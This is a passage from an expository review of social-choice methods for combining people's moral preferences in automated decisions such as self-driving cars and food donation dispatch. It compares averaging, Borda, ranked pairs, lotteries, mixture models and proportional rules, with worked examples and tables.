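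Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, offer a remedy that uses other people's answers to fill the gaps. They assume that each person belongs to a group, such as a country, whose members' weights follow a normal distribution:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g).$$

Here $w^g$ is the group's average and $\Sigma^g$ describes how the weights vary and which ones vary together. For example, people in a culture that values infants highly probably value pregnant women highly too, so an answer about one is evidence about the other. In this *hierarchical* model, the computer estimates the group and its members together. Someone who has answered few questions gets weights close to the group's average, and further answers can move those weights away from it.

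Kim and colleagues tested the hierarchical model on 10,000 Moral Machine users. They took each person's first 13 answers, fitted the model to eight of them and predicted the other five. They repeated this with samples of 4 to 128 people, treating each sample as one group. The predictions improved as the sample grew, since each new person added information about the group. When they estimated each person separately, as Noothigattu and colleagues had done, adding people made no difference. The hierarchical model also did better than one that gave everybody the same weights, so even eight answers contain some information about the individual.

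Another of their results suggests that the fitted weights reflect something real about how people judge. Across 22,451 judgments, 1,727 American users took longer on average when the model's probability was closer to one half.

However, the remedy can hide majority cycles. A group whose weights follow a normal distribution cannot have a majority cycle, for the same reason as in the simulations. The model assumes this distribution, and although enough answers can outweigh the assumption, eight or 14 per person often will not. The estimates would then pull three camps that each care about a single attribute toward the group average, and a cycle among them could disappear. The model may therefore predict individual answers better but be worse at showing whether the group has a cycle. Cycles between groups can still show up in the estimates, since each group has its own average.

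### A majority and a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask how averaging treats a minority. Their model divides a population into two groups whose members all share the same weights within each group. The minority makes up a share $\alpha < 1/2$ of the population. Both weight vectors have length one, and the differences between pairs of options are equally likely to point in any direction.

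Under these assumptions, only the angle between two lists of weights matters. Two people with weights at an angle of 90 degrees disagree about half of all pairs, and at 180 degrees they disagree about every pair. When the two groups disagree, the proportion of cases in which the averaged weights side with the minority is

$$\frac{\text{angle between the average and the majority}}{\text{angle between the minority and the majority}}.$$

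The results for three sizes of minority are as follows:

| Minority's share of the population | Wins at 30° | Wins at 90° | Wins at 150° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.7% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 39.8% | 37.4% | 25.5% |

The minority always wins less than its share of disputes, and the shortfall grows with the angle between the two groups' weights. At 30 degrees the shortfall is very small. At 150 degrees, where the groups disagree about five pairs in six, a 30 per cent minority wins only one dispute in eight. When the weights are nearly opposite, most of what the minority adds to the average cancels part of the majority's weights, which shortens the average vector but barely changes its direction.

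But a majority vote on each pair would give this minority no influence, because the larger group would win every dispute. For the same reason, two uniform groups of unequal size can never produce a cycle. Honest averaging gives the minority more influence than majority rule does, though less than a proportional share.

This advantage can disappear if people answer strategically. Suppose that 70 per cent care only about lives and 30 per cent only about lawfulness. If everyone answers honestly, the average weights are 0.7 on lives and 0.3 on lawfulness. If the larger group instead reports a weight of about 0.90 on lives and −0.43 on lawfulness, as if it slightly preferred to spare people who break the law, the average weight on lawfulness falls to zero. The car then follows the larger group in every case. The minority cannot do better than answer honestly, so neither group has a reason to change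 its answers.

Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel the minority's report in this way. Whenever there is a *pure strategy equilibrium*, a pair of definite reports that neither side wants to change, the majority wins every dispute. No such equilibrium exists when the groups are similar in size and have nearly opposite views. With a 40 per cent minority, this happens when the groups' views are at least about 138 degrees apart.

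How far this applies to real systems depends on who the raters are. Feffer and colleagues let people report their weights directly, whereas a Moral Machine user could only answer a handful of random dilemmas in a game that didn't control a real car. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members need not coordinate if they know the direction of the average and the group sizes. Even so, one person among 1.3 million has almost no effect on the average and little reason to work out a strategic answer. A few dozen people training an algorithm that will affect their own work each have more influence and more to gain.

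Feffer and colleagues also consider replacing the average. Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie in their model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The median also fails in the example with 100 raters, where each attribute gets a weight of zero from more than half of the raters, so all three medians are zero and the options tie. Choosing one person at random and following that person's weights gives the minority its exact share on average and gives nobody a reason to lie. The obvious objection is that a lottery among voters would then decide who lives.

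### Food donations and separate models

One system of this kind keeps the individual models. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers decided by hand where each donation should go, and one dispatcher sometimes handled more than 100 a day. Twenty per cent of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to the neediest recipients often means a longer drive for the volunteers, so the people involved have different interests.

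The study began with 23 participants, drawn from donors, recipients, volunteers and the organisation's staff. Participants could train a random utility model by comparing pairs of possible recipients, or write a scoring rule themselves. They then saw both models with examples of each model's decisions and chose the one that better reflected their beliefs.

When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. In Lee and colleagues' illustration, one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. First place earns two points and second place one, so b wins with three points to two for a and one for c. A human dispatcher sees the combined ranking, along with each option's Borda score and its average rank within each group of stakeholders. The dispatcher can therefore see when, for example, volunteers and recipients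 disagree about an option, which a single averaged model would not show.

The individual models were fitted to far better data than those for the Moral Machine. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that each person made roughly 100 comparisons between options with seven features, and that the models predicted about 90 per cent of comparisons correctly. Lee and colleagues found that, on the organisation's historical data, the algorithm distributed donations more equitably than the dispatchers had, without a loss of efficiency. That test measured need and driving distance, but did not examine whether the choices matched what most participants wanted.

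Kahng and colleagues, who include Noothigattu and Procaccia from the 2018 project, explain that the food system doesn't need an averaging step because it has few voters and no split-second decisions, so it can use every voter's model each time. They also say the earlier averaging carried a "possibly significant loss to accuracy", which is more cautious than the 2018 paper's assessment of its own results.

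Without a summary model, the designers had to choose a voting rule, and Kahng and colleagues chose one by asking which rules still give the right result when the models make mistakes. They assume that each person has a true ranking and that the predicted ranking is a random distortion of it, which is less likely the more pairs it reverses. They prove that if one option's average Borda score is sufficiently far above another's, the chance that prediction errors reverse the two falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also show that no rule satisfying pairwise majority consistency has this protection, by constructing a case in which every such rule will probably reverse two options despite substantial margins.

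Prediction errors can reverse a narrow majority. Suppose 12 of 23 people prefer one recipient and 11 prefer another, and each prediction has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The predicted majority will favour the wrong recipient about 38 per cent of the time. A recipient's Borda score also draws on each person's comparisons of that recipient with all the others, so a few errors on one pair matter less.

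This is a good reason to prefer Borda when predictions are noisy, but it concerns only whether the system reproduces the Borda result for people's true preferences, not whether that result is right. Keeping the models separate preserves any cycle, so a designer could search the predicted rankings for one, but the Borda count does not report it. If the participants were split 40:30:30 over three recipients, as in the running example, the list would place A first and C last. If B could not accept food that day, the same models would place C above A by 60 to 40.

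### The case for averaging

Noothigattu and colleagues define *stability* as the property that an option that wins in a larger set also wins in any smaller set that still contains it. They show that a Borda count can violate this. If half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v, then x wins. If u and v are removed, y wins, although no voter has changed how they rank x and y. With the averaged model, both Borda and Copeland are stable, because the winner is always the available option with the highest utility.

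Stability matters for a machine that will face many different sets of options, since people would find it hard to trust a car whose choice between two groups depended on a third group it would not spare anyway. Majority voting cannot guarantee stability when there is a cycle. Whichever of A, B and C wins the three-way vote, removing one of the others makes it lose. A designer who wants consistent choices must then overrule some majority, and averaging does so with a fixed, public formula that takes almost no time to apply.

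The other main argument for averaging is that it takes account of how much people care. In the choice between A and C, the average favours A because the 40 raters who count lives see twice as large a difference as the other 60 do, and 40 × 2 is more than 60 × 1. A majority vote ignores the size of the difference. Nitzan and Nitzan's *Balancing Democracy* describes a conflict between respecting majorities and recognising the intensity of preferences, and judges each voting rule by the expected damage to the principle it violates. By that measure, majority rule does better than Borda, although plurality does better than both. The comparison does not cover averaged weights, but it suggests that taking intensity into account can do more harm by overruling majorities than it does good.

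The argument from intensity also requires weights that measure intensity. The weights do this to some extent within one person's answers, since the ratio between two weights shows how much of one attribute the person would give up for another, but they don't measure differences in intensity between people. In a Thurstone–Mosteller model, someone who chooses the better of two options 98 per cent of the time has weights about twice as large as someone who does so 84 per cent of the time. Averaging the weights gives the first person about twice the influence, even if both care equally and the second was just less careful.

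Scaling everyone's weights to the same length, as Feffer and colleagues do, would remove this advantage, but it would also treat a person who barely cares about any of the outcomes the same as one who cares deeply. With or without this scaling, the justification for overruling 60 raters is that the other 40 prefer A more strongly, which is an assumption about how to compare people.

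## Methods that do not force one scale

A designer who doesn't want to assume how strongly each person feels can use the majority votes directly. Several voting rules do this, and they differ mainly in how they handle cycles.

### Rules that follow the majorities

*Copeland's rule* ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the 40:30:30 example, each option wins one contest, so all three tie. The Smith set, which Dong and colleagues adapted for their elections between country models, also contains all three. Either result shows that the majorities don't single out a winner, so the choice has to be made some other way.

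*Ranked pairs* also uses the size of the majorities. It goes through them from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless doing so would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the example, it accepts A over B and B over C, with 70 votes each, and then rejects C over A, with 60. The result is A, B, C, the same order as the fitted scale.

Bradley–Terry and ranked pairs can also produce different rankings. In the cycle where 55 raters prefer A to B, 85 prefer B to C and 55 prefer C to A, Bradley–Terry ranks the options B, A, C, which contradicts both 55-rater majorities. Ranked pairs keeps the 85-rater majority and uses a tie-break to choose which 55-rater majority to keep, so its ranking contradicts only one majority.

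Small changes in raters' rankings can sharply change the result of ranked pairs. If every rater holds one of the rankings ABC, BCA or CAB and the majorities form a cycle, exactly one group opposes each majority, so the largest group opposes the narrowest one. Ranked pairs drops that majority, which leaves the largest group's ranking. With groups of 34, 33 and 33, one person moving from the first group to the second would change the winner from A to B. The narrowest majority is also the one most likely to change because of sampling error, or if raters can report indecision.

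A *maximal lottery* changes more gradually. It chooses an option at random, with probabilities such that no fixed option would beat the draw on average. If $m_{XY}$ is the margin by which X beats Y, and is negative if X loses, the probabilities $p_X$ must satisfy

$$\sum_X p_X\, m_{XY} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every option } Y.$$

In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins in the example are 40 for A over B, 40 for B over C and 20 for C over A, so the lottery picks A with a probability of 40 per cent, B with 20 and C with 40. The lottery's average margin against A, for example, is zero, because C's win by 20 contributes 0.4 × 20 = 8 and B's loss by 40 contributes 0.2 × −40 = −8. With groups of 34, 33 and 33, one person changing their mind would move each probability by at most two percentage points.

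The lottery picks C as often as A, even though the fitted scale ranks C last. But it leaves a matter of life and death to chance, and the same objection applies to following one rater picked at random.

The rules differ more clearly from a fitted scale when the car has only two options:

| Method | A, B and C possible | Only A and C possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scale fitted to all three | A | A |
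| Copeland's rule or Smith set | three-way tie | C |
| Ranked pairs | A | C |
| Maximal lottery | A 40%, B 20%, C 40% | C |
| One rater picked at random | A 40%, B 30%, C 30% | A 40%, C 60% |

When A and C are the only options, the three majority-based methods choose C, in line with the 60 raters who prefer it to A. As a result, their choices can depend on which other options are available. For example, removing B changes the ranked pairs choice from A to C.

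These rules also need a vote on every pair that might arise, so a working system would have to predict the votes, as the food donation system does. In that case, Kahng and colleagues' result on prediction errors counts against majority-based rules.

### Models with more than one scale

Another approach is to keep a statistical model but let it represent a cycle. A *mixture model* assumes that the raters belong to several groups, each with its own scale. If group $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the raters, the Bradley–Terry version is

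$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \sigma(u_{kA} - u_{kB}).$$

A model with three groups of raters, in shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, reproduces the majorities of 70, 70 and 60 per cent almost exactly when the utility gaps between options are large within each group. Each group's scale corresponds to a priority that some raters hold, so the model also captures why the majorities form a cycle.

Pooled totals are not enough to fit a model that gives each group of raters its own utility scale. With three options and three groups, there are eight numbers to estimate from three pairwise vote shares: two utility gaps for each group, plus the groups' relative sizes, two of which are free. The researcher therefore needs several answers from each person. Even with a perfect fit, the designer has to choose a voting rule.

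A random utility model without groups can also produce a cycle if the noise differs from one option to another. For example, suppose die A has the faces 2, 2, 4, 4, 9, 9, die B has 1, 1, 6, 6, 8, 8, and die C has 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 5/9. But Makhijani and Ugander (2018) point out in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that, with independent noise and three options, the weakest of the three probabilities cannot exceed about 61.8 per cent. Three equal groups of consistent raters produce majorities of 66.7 per cent, so no model with independent noise can match them.

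Makhijani and Ugander propose a *Majority Vote model*, which has no such limit. Each option has three scores instead of one utility. In a comparison, the model adds separate noise to each score, and the option that comes out higher on at least two of the three wins. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are A's chances of being higher on each score, then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3.$$

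They prove that the model can match the vote shares among any three options as closely as desired. Their construction makes each option almost certain to win one of the three scores, so that the remaining score decides the contest. With normal noise, these scores match the example:

- A = (0.52, 0, 0)
- B = (0, −9.48, 10)
- C = (10, −10, 0.25)

A is practically certain to beat B on the second score and lose to B on the third, so the result depends on the first score, which A wins 70 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, B beats C 70 per cent of the time and C beats A 60 per cent of the time.

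These scores do not correspond to lives, youth or lawfulness. The model preserves the cycle but misrepresents the raters who caused it. It describes a single chooser who counts scores and often gives cyclic answers, whereas all 100 raters are consistent and none counts anything. With only three options, the model can also fit any vote shares.

### Why a model with cycles is harder to fit

Fitting a Bradley–Terry scale is easy because its log-likelihood is concave, so it has no separate peaks. Makhijani and Ugander prove that a model that can represent a cycle cannot, in general, have a concave log-likelihood.

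Let $f(x, y)$ be the probability that an option with scores $x$ beats one with scores $y$. Since $f(x,y) + f(y,x) = 1$, two identical options must tie, so $f(x,x) = 1/2$. Now suppose that three options with scores $a$, $b$ and $c$ form a cycle, so that $f(a,b)$, $f(b,c)$ and $f(c,a)$ are all above one half. The average of the pairs $(a,b)$, $(b,c)$ and $(c,a)$ is $(m,m)$, where $m$ is the average of the three options' scores. If $\log f$ were concave, its value at this average would be at least the average of its three values:

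$$\log f(m,m) \ge \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\log f(a,b) + \log f(b,c) + \log f(c,a)\big] > \log\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

But $f(m,m)$ is exactly one half, which is a contradiction. Makhijani and Ugander combine the pairs in several steps, but averaging all three at once is quicker. The result also covers mixtures of scales.

A fitting algorithm may therefore stop at a peak lower than the best fit. Makhijani and Ugander ran each fit five times and always reached almost the same value, so this was not a serious problem in their tests. Researchers can avoid the problem by fitting a separate scale to each rater and counting each scale as a vote. Each fit is then concave, and the votes can still form a cycle, but every rater has to answer enough questions to fit a scale.

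### How the Majority Vote model did on real data

Makhijani and Ugander tested their model on ranked ballots from seven elections, ratings of 100 jokes, and results from a fighting game with 35 characters. None of the data concern moral choices.

| Data | Sets of three options | Cycles in the data | Cycles the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven elections | 1,757 | 29 | 7 |
| Jokes | 161,700 | 90 | 49 |
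| Fighting game | 6,545 | 476 | 167 |

Cycles were rare among jokes and candidates and much more common in the game, where one character's strengths may work especially well against another's. The model predicted fewer cycles than the data contained, but some of the observed cycles may be due to chance in close contests.

For the jokes, the typical error in the model's predicted vote shares was about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for two other models that can represent cycles. For the elections, all three performed about equally well. The table of errors doesn't include an ordinary Thurstone or Bradley–Terry scale, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a researcher would gain by giving up a single scale. For the game, a Thurstone scale and the Majority Vote model made largely similar predictions, except for particular pairs.

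### Removing majorities until a scale fits

Nasipuri and colleagues proposed a method in October 2026 that goes the other way. They keep a single scale but require it to respect as many majorities as possible. An option's utility is a weighted sum of its features plus a small correction of its own, which they call *slack*:

$$r(c) = \theta \cdot x_c + \varepsilon_c.$$

In the earlier case, three options $a$, $b$ and $c$ have levels 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. No weight gives the order $b$, $c$, $a$, but a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 for $b$ give utilities of 0 for $a$, 2.001 for $b$ and 2 for $c$.

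The method finds the weights that need the smallest total correction while keeping the winner of every required comparison ahead by at least a fixed margin. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The required comparisons are all the unanimous ones and as many of the other majorities as a ranking allows.

Nasipuri and colleagues break cycles by ordering the options by how many majority contests they lose, from fewest to most, and removing every majority preference that goes against this order. They prove that this never removes a unanimous preference and keeps a Condorcet winner in first place if there is one.

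In the 40:30:30 example, each option loses once, so the order depends on a tie-break. The order A, B, C removes only the majority for C over A, while A, C, B removes both that majority and the one for B over C. Unlike ranked pairs, counting losses ignores that a majority of 60 votes is narrower than one of 70. If the tie-break gives A, B, C, no correction is needed, because weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 already produce that order. Putting all the weight on lives produces it too, and the method gives no basis for choosing between the two sets of weights. Slack compensates for features that can't express a ranking, but it doesn't address the cycle, which the method resolves before fitting.

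The corrections belong to particular options, so they can't help with a new one. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second version that also penalises the weights when they fail, without the corrections, to keep the required comparisons in order. They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written about a political topic. They sampled 500 topics, or 2,000 statements, and described each statement with 768 numbers.

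| Method | All violations | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majorities reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with feature weights | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Second version with slack | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The total fell by 16.12 percentage points, or about 92 per cent. But the percentages count only the comparisons that remain after the method breaks the cycles, so a majority it removed can't appear as a violation. Nasipuri and colleagues do not report how many majorities the method removed.

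They also measured violations on the same comparisons that they used to fit the weights. Four statements per topic give at most 3,000 comparisons, and 768 weights can fit a great many of them. When they compressed the features to 150 numbers, the new method reversed 23.48 per cent of comparisons and Bradley–Terry reversed 25.71 per cent, but Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous preferences (8.34 per cent compared with 9.26 per cent). Much of the improvement therefore seems to depend on having many features, and the test doesn't show whether it would hold for new statements.

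### Sharing decisions over time

A system that makes many decisions can satisfy different people at different times. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study rules that aim to give a group with 30 per cent of the voters about 30 per cent of the decisions. Voters approve one or more options in each round, and the rule takes account of which voters approved the winning options in earlier rounds.

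One such rule, the *Method of Equal Shares*, gives each voter the same budget of imaginary money. Each decision costs the voters' combined budget divided by the number of decisions, and the voters who approve the chosen option pay for it. Suppose that the 100 raters each have a budget of 1, face the accident with A, B and C ten times, and approve only their favourite. Each decision then costs 10. The 40 raters who count lives can pay for four decisions, and each of the other groups can pay for three. A therefore wins four times and B and C three times each, whereas the fitted scale would choose A all ten times.

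The Method of Equal Shares reflects the sizes of the groups without resolving the cycle, and it doesn't require data on how strongly anyone feels. But if raters approve only their favourites, it ignores how they rank the rest. It also requires the number of decisions to be known in advance, which isn't possible for a car. A related rule, Sequential Phragmén, doesn't require this number and still gives proportional guarantees to groups whose members agree with each other.

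Chandak and colleagues tried these rules on the Moral Machine data. They fitted a Plackett–Luce model to each of the 197 countries with more than 100 answers and treated the models as voters. For comparison, they fitted one combined model to 100 answers from each country. Each of the 100 rounds had 100 options, and every country model approved its favourite. In random samples of options, the countries mostly approved the same ones, so for their main test Chandak and colleagues drew from the 500 options that the models ranked most differently in a pool of 240,000.

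The combined model chose the same option as a simple count of approvals in 84 per cent of rounds. Five rules designed to share decisions agreed with those two methods less often. These rules distributed approved decisions much more equally among the countries, and countries at the 25th percentile of approval approved more decisions. Training on the same number of answers from every country thus did not give each country proportional influence on the result.

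The options were chosen for disagreement, so the experiment shows what can happen when countries differ but doesn't measure how often they differ. Each country also had one vote regardless of its population, and each country's model already hides disagreement within that country.

Sharing decisions can leave people almost as well off on average. Chandak and colleagues also used ballots from US elections, including ballots from 41 voting districts in one Californian county, with an average of 32 contests per district. A proportional rule that considers all the contests together gave voters more equal results than choosing the most popular option in each contest, and voters approved of almost the same number of outcomes on average.

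For a self-driving car, the more serious problem is that the right response to an accident would depend on earlier accidents. One pedestrian might die in a situation where another survived because it was a different group of raters' turn to decide. That seems much harder to justify than alternating between recipients of donated food, since a food pantry that misses one delivery can receive the next. Chandak and colleagues say their results do not show that such models are ready to automate moral decisions.

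### Proportional influence with fixed weights

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, ask whether a single fixed set of weights can also treat groups proportionally. They require that a group with a share $\alpha$ of the population agree with at least a share $\alpha$ of the pairwise comparisons in the system's rankings, averaged over many decisions. Averaging the weights fails this test when a majority and a minority have exactly opposite weights, because the minority then disagrees with every comparison.

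Baharav and colleagues replace the average with the *angular mean*, the direction that makes the weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's weights as small as possible. Suppose that a majority and a minority are $\beta$ degrees apart and that the chosen direction lies $\varphi$ degrees from the majority. The angular mean minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\varphi^2 + \alpha(\beta-\varphi)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the minority's share, and the solution is $\varphi = \alpha\beta$. When the two groups disagree about a pair, the minority wins a proportion $\varphi/\beta$ of the time, which is exactly $\alpha$. A 30 per cent minority at 150 degrees from the majority therefore wins 30 per cent of disputes, compared with 12.5 per cent when the system averages the weights.

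With more than two groups, they prove that the angular mean meets their requirement, apart from exceptional cases, if the options are spread equally in all directions. But the requirement is fairly weak, because tossing a coin for every pair would agree with everyone half the time, which is more than the requirement guarantees to any group that makes up less than half of the total.

For the 100 raters, the angular mean gives weights in the proportions 0.39, 0.31 and 0.31, hardly different from the ordinary average. The raters who care about lives would agree with the result on about 73 per cent of random comparisons and the others on about 68 per cent, so every group gets far more than its proportional share. The method still ranks the three accidents A, B, C, and 60 raters still lose every choice between A and C. Proportional agreement over all possible pairs therefore does not guarantee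 proportional agreement on the pairs that form a cycle.

Baharav and colleagues also prove that no fixed set of weights can guarantee proportionality within each batch of options, although the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches get larger. A list of 50 possible recipients for a food donation contains 1,225 pairs over which to balance different groups, but a car's choice between two outcomes involves only one pair, so the result either matches a rater's preference or doesn't.

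The researchers compared five methods on three real data sets, including the Moral Machine and the food donation study. In the original data, people's weights were similar enough that every method easily met the requirement. When the researchers selected subsets with more disagreement, the angular mean was substantially more proportional than the ordinary average. A sequential version of the Borda count did better still, because it can adjust each ranking to what came before and produce rankings that no set of weights allows.

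### The case for keeping a scale

A machine in an emergency has to choose, and the fitted scale ranks A first, the option with the smallest majority against it. Ranked pairs also selects A, using a different method. If the system needs one choice from all three options, the cycle alone is not an argument against the scale.

A fixed scale also lets anyone check the weights before the system makes a decision, which is partly why Baharav and colleagues use only fixed weights. The same accident always gets the same response, and the choice is stable, which none of the majority-based rules guarantees.

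The Borda order ranks the options by how well they do overall against the alternatives, which is useful to know even when no option wins every contest. Bradley–Terry produces the same order when every pair gets the same number of questions.

Borda also avoids an awkward feature of majority rule, which is that adding raters who collectively favor no option can change the winner. Suppose 30 raters rank the options BAC and 20 rank them ABC, so B beats both A and C. Another 90 raters then join, split equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Among these 90, each option wins one contest by 60 to 30 and loses another by the same margin. Yet in the combined group A beats both B and C by 80 to 60, so the Condorcet winner changes from B to A. Under Borda, the added raters give every option 90 more votes, and B stays first with 170 votes to A's 160.

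Someone who favours majority rule can reply that 60 of the 90 newcomers prefer A to B, so the contest between A and B has changed. Borda treats that preference as cancelled by what the same people think of C. The two sides disagree about whether a choice between two outcomes should depend on a third. For a committee ranking food pantries, it seems reasonable to compare all of them. It is less obvious why the choice for a car that can only hit one of two groups should depend on how raters would have judged a third group that isn't there.

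This defence covers only a scale that follows the Borda order. If the order depends on how often each pair appeared in the questionnaire, nobody has offered a reason to regard it as a fair compromise between the raters. Nor has anyone offered one for a scale that has to be a weighted sum of features and overrules a preference that all the raters share.
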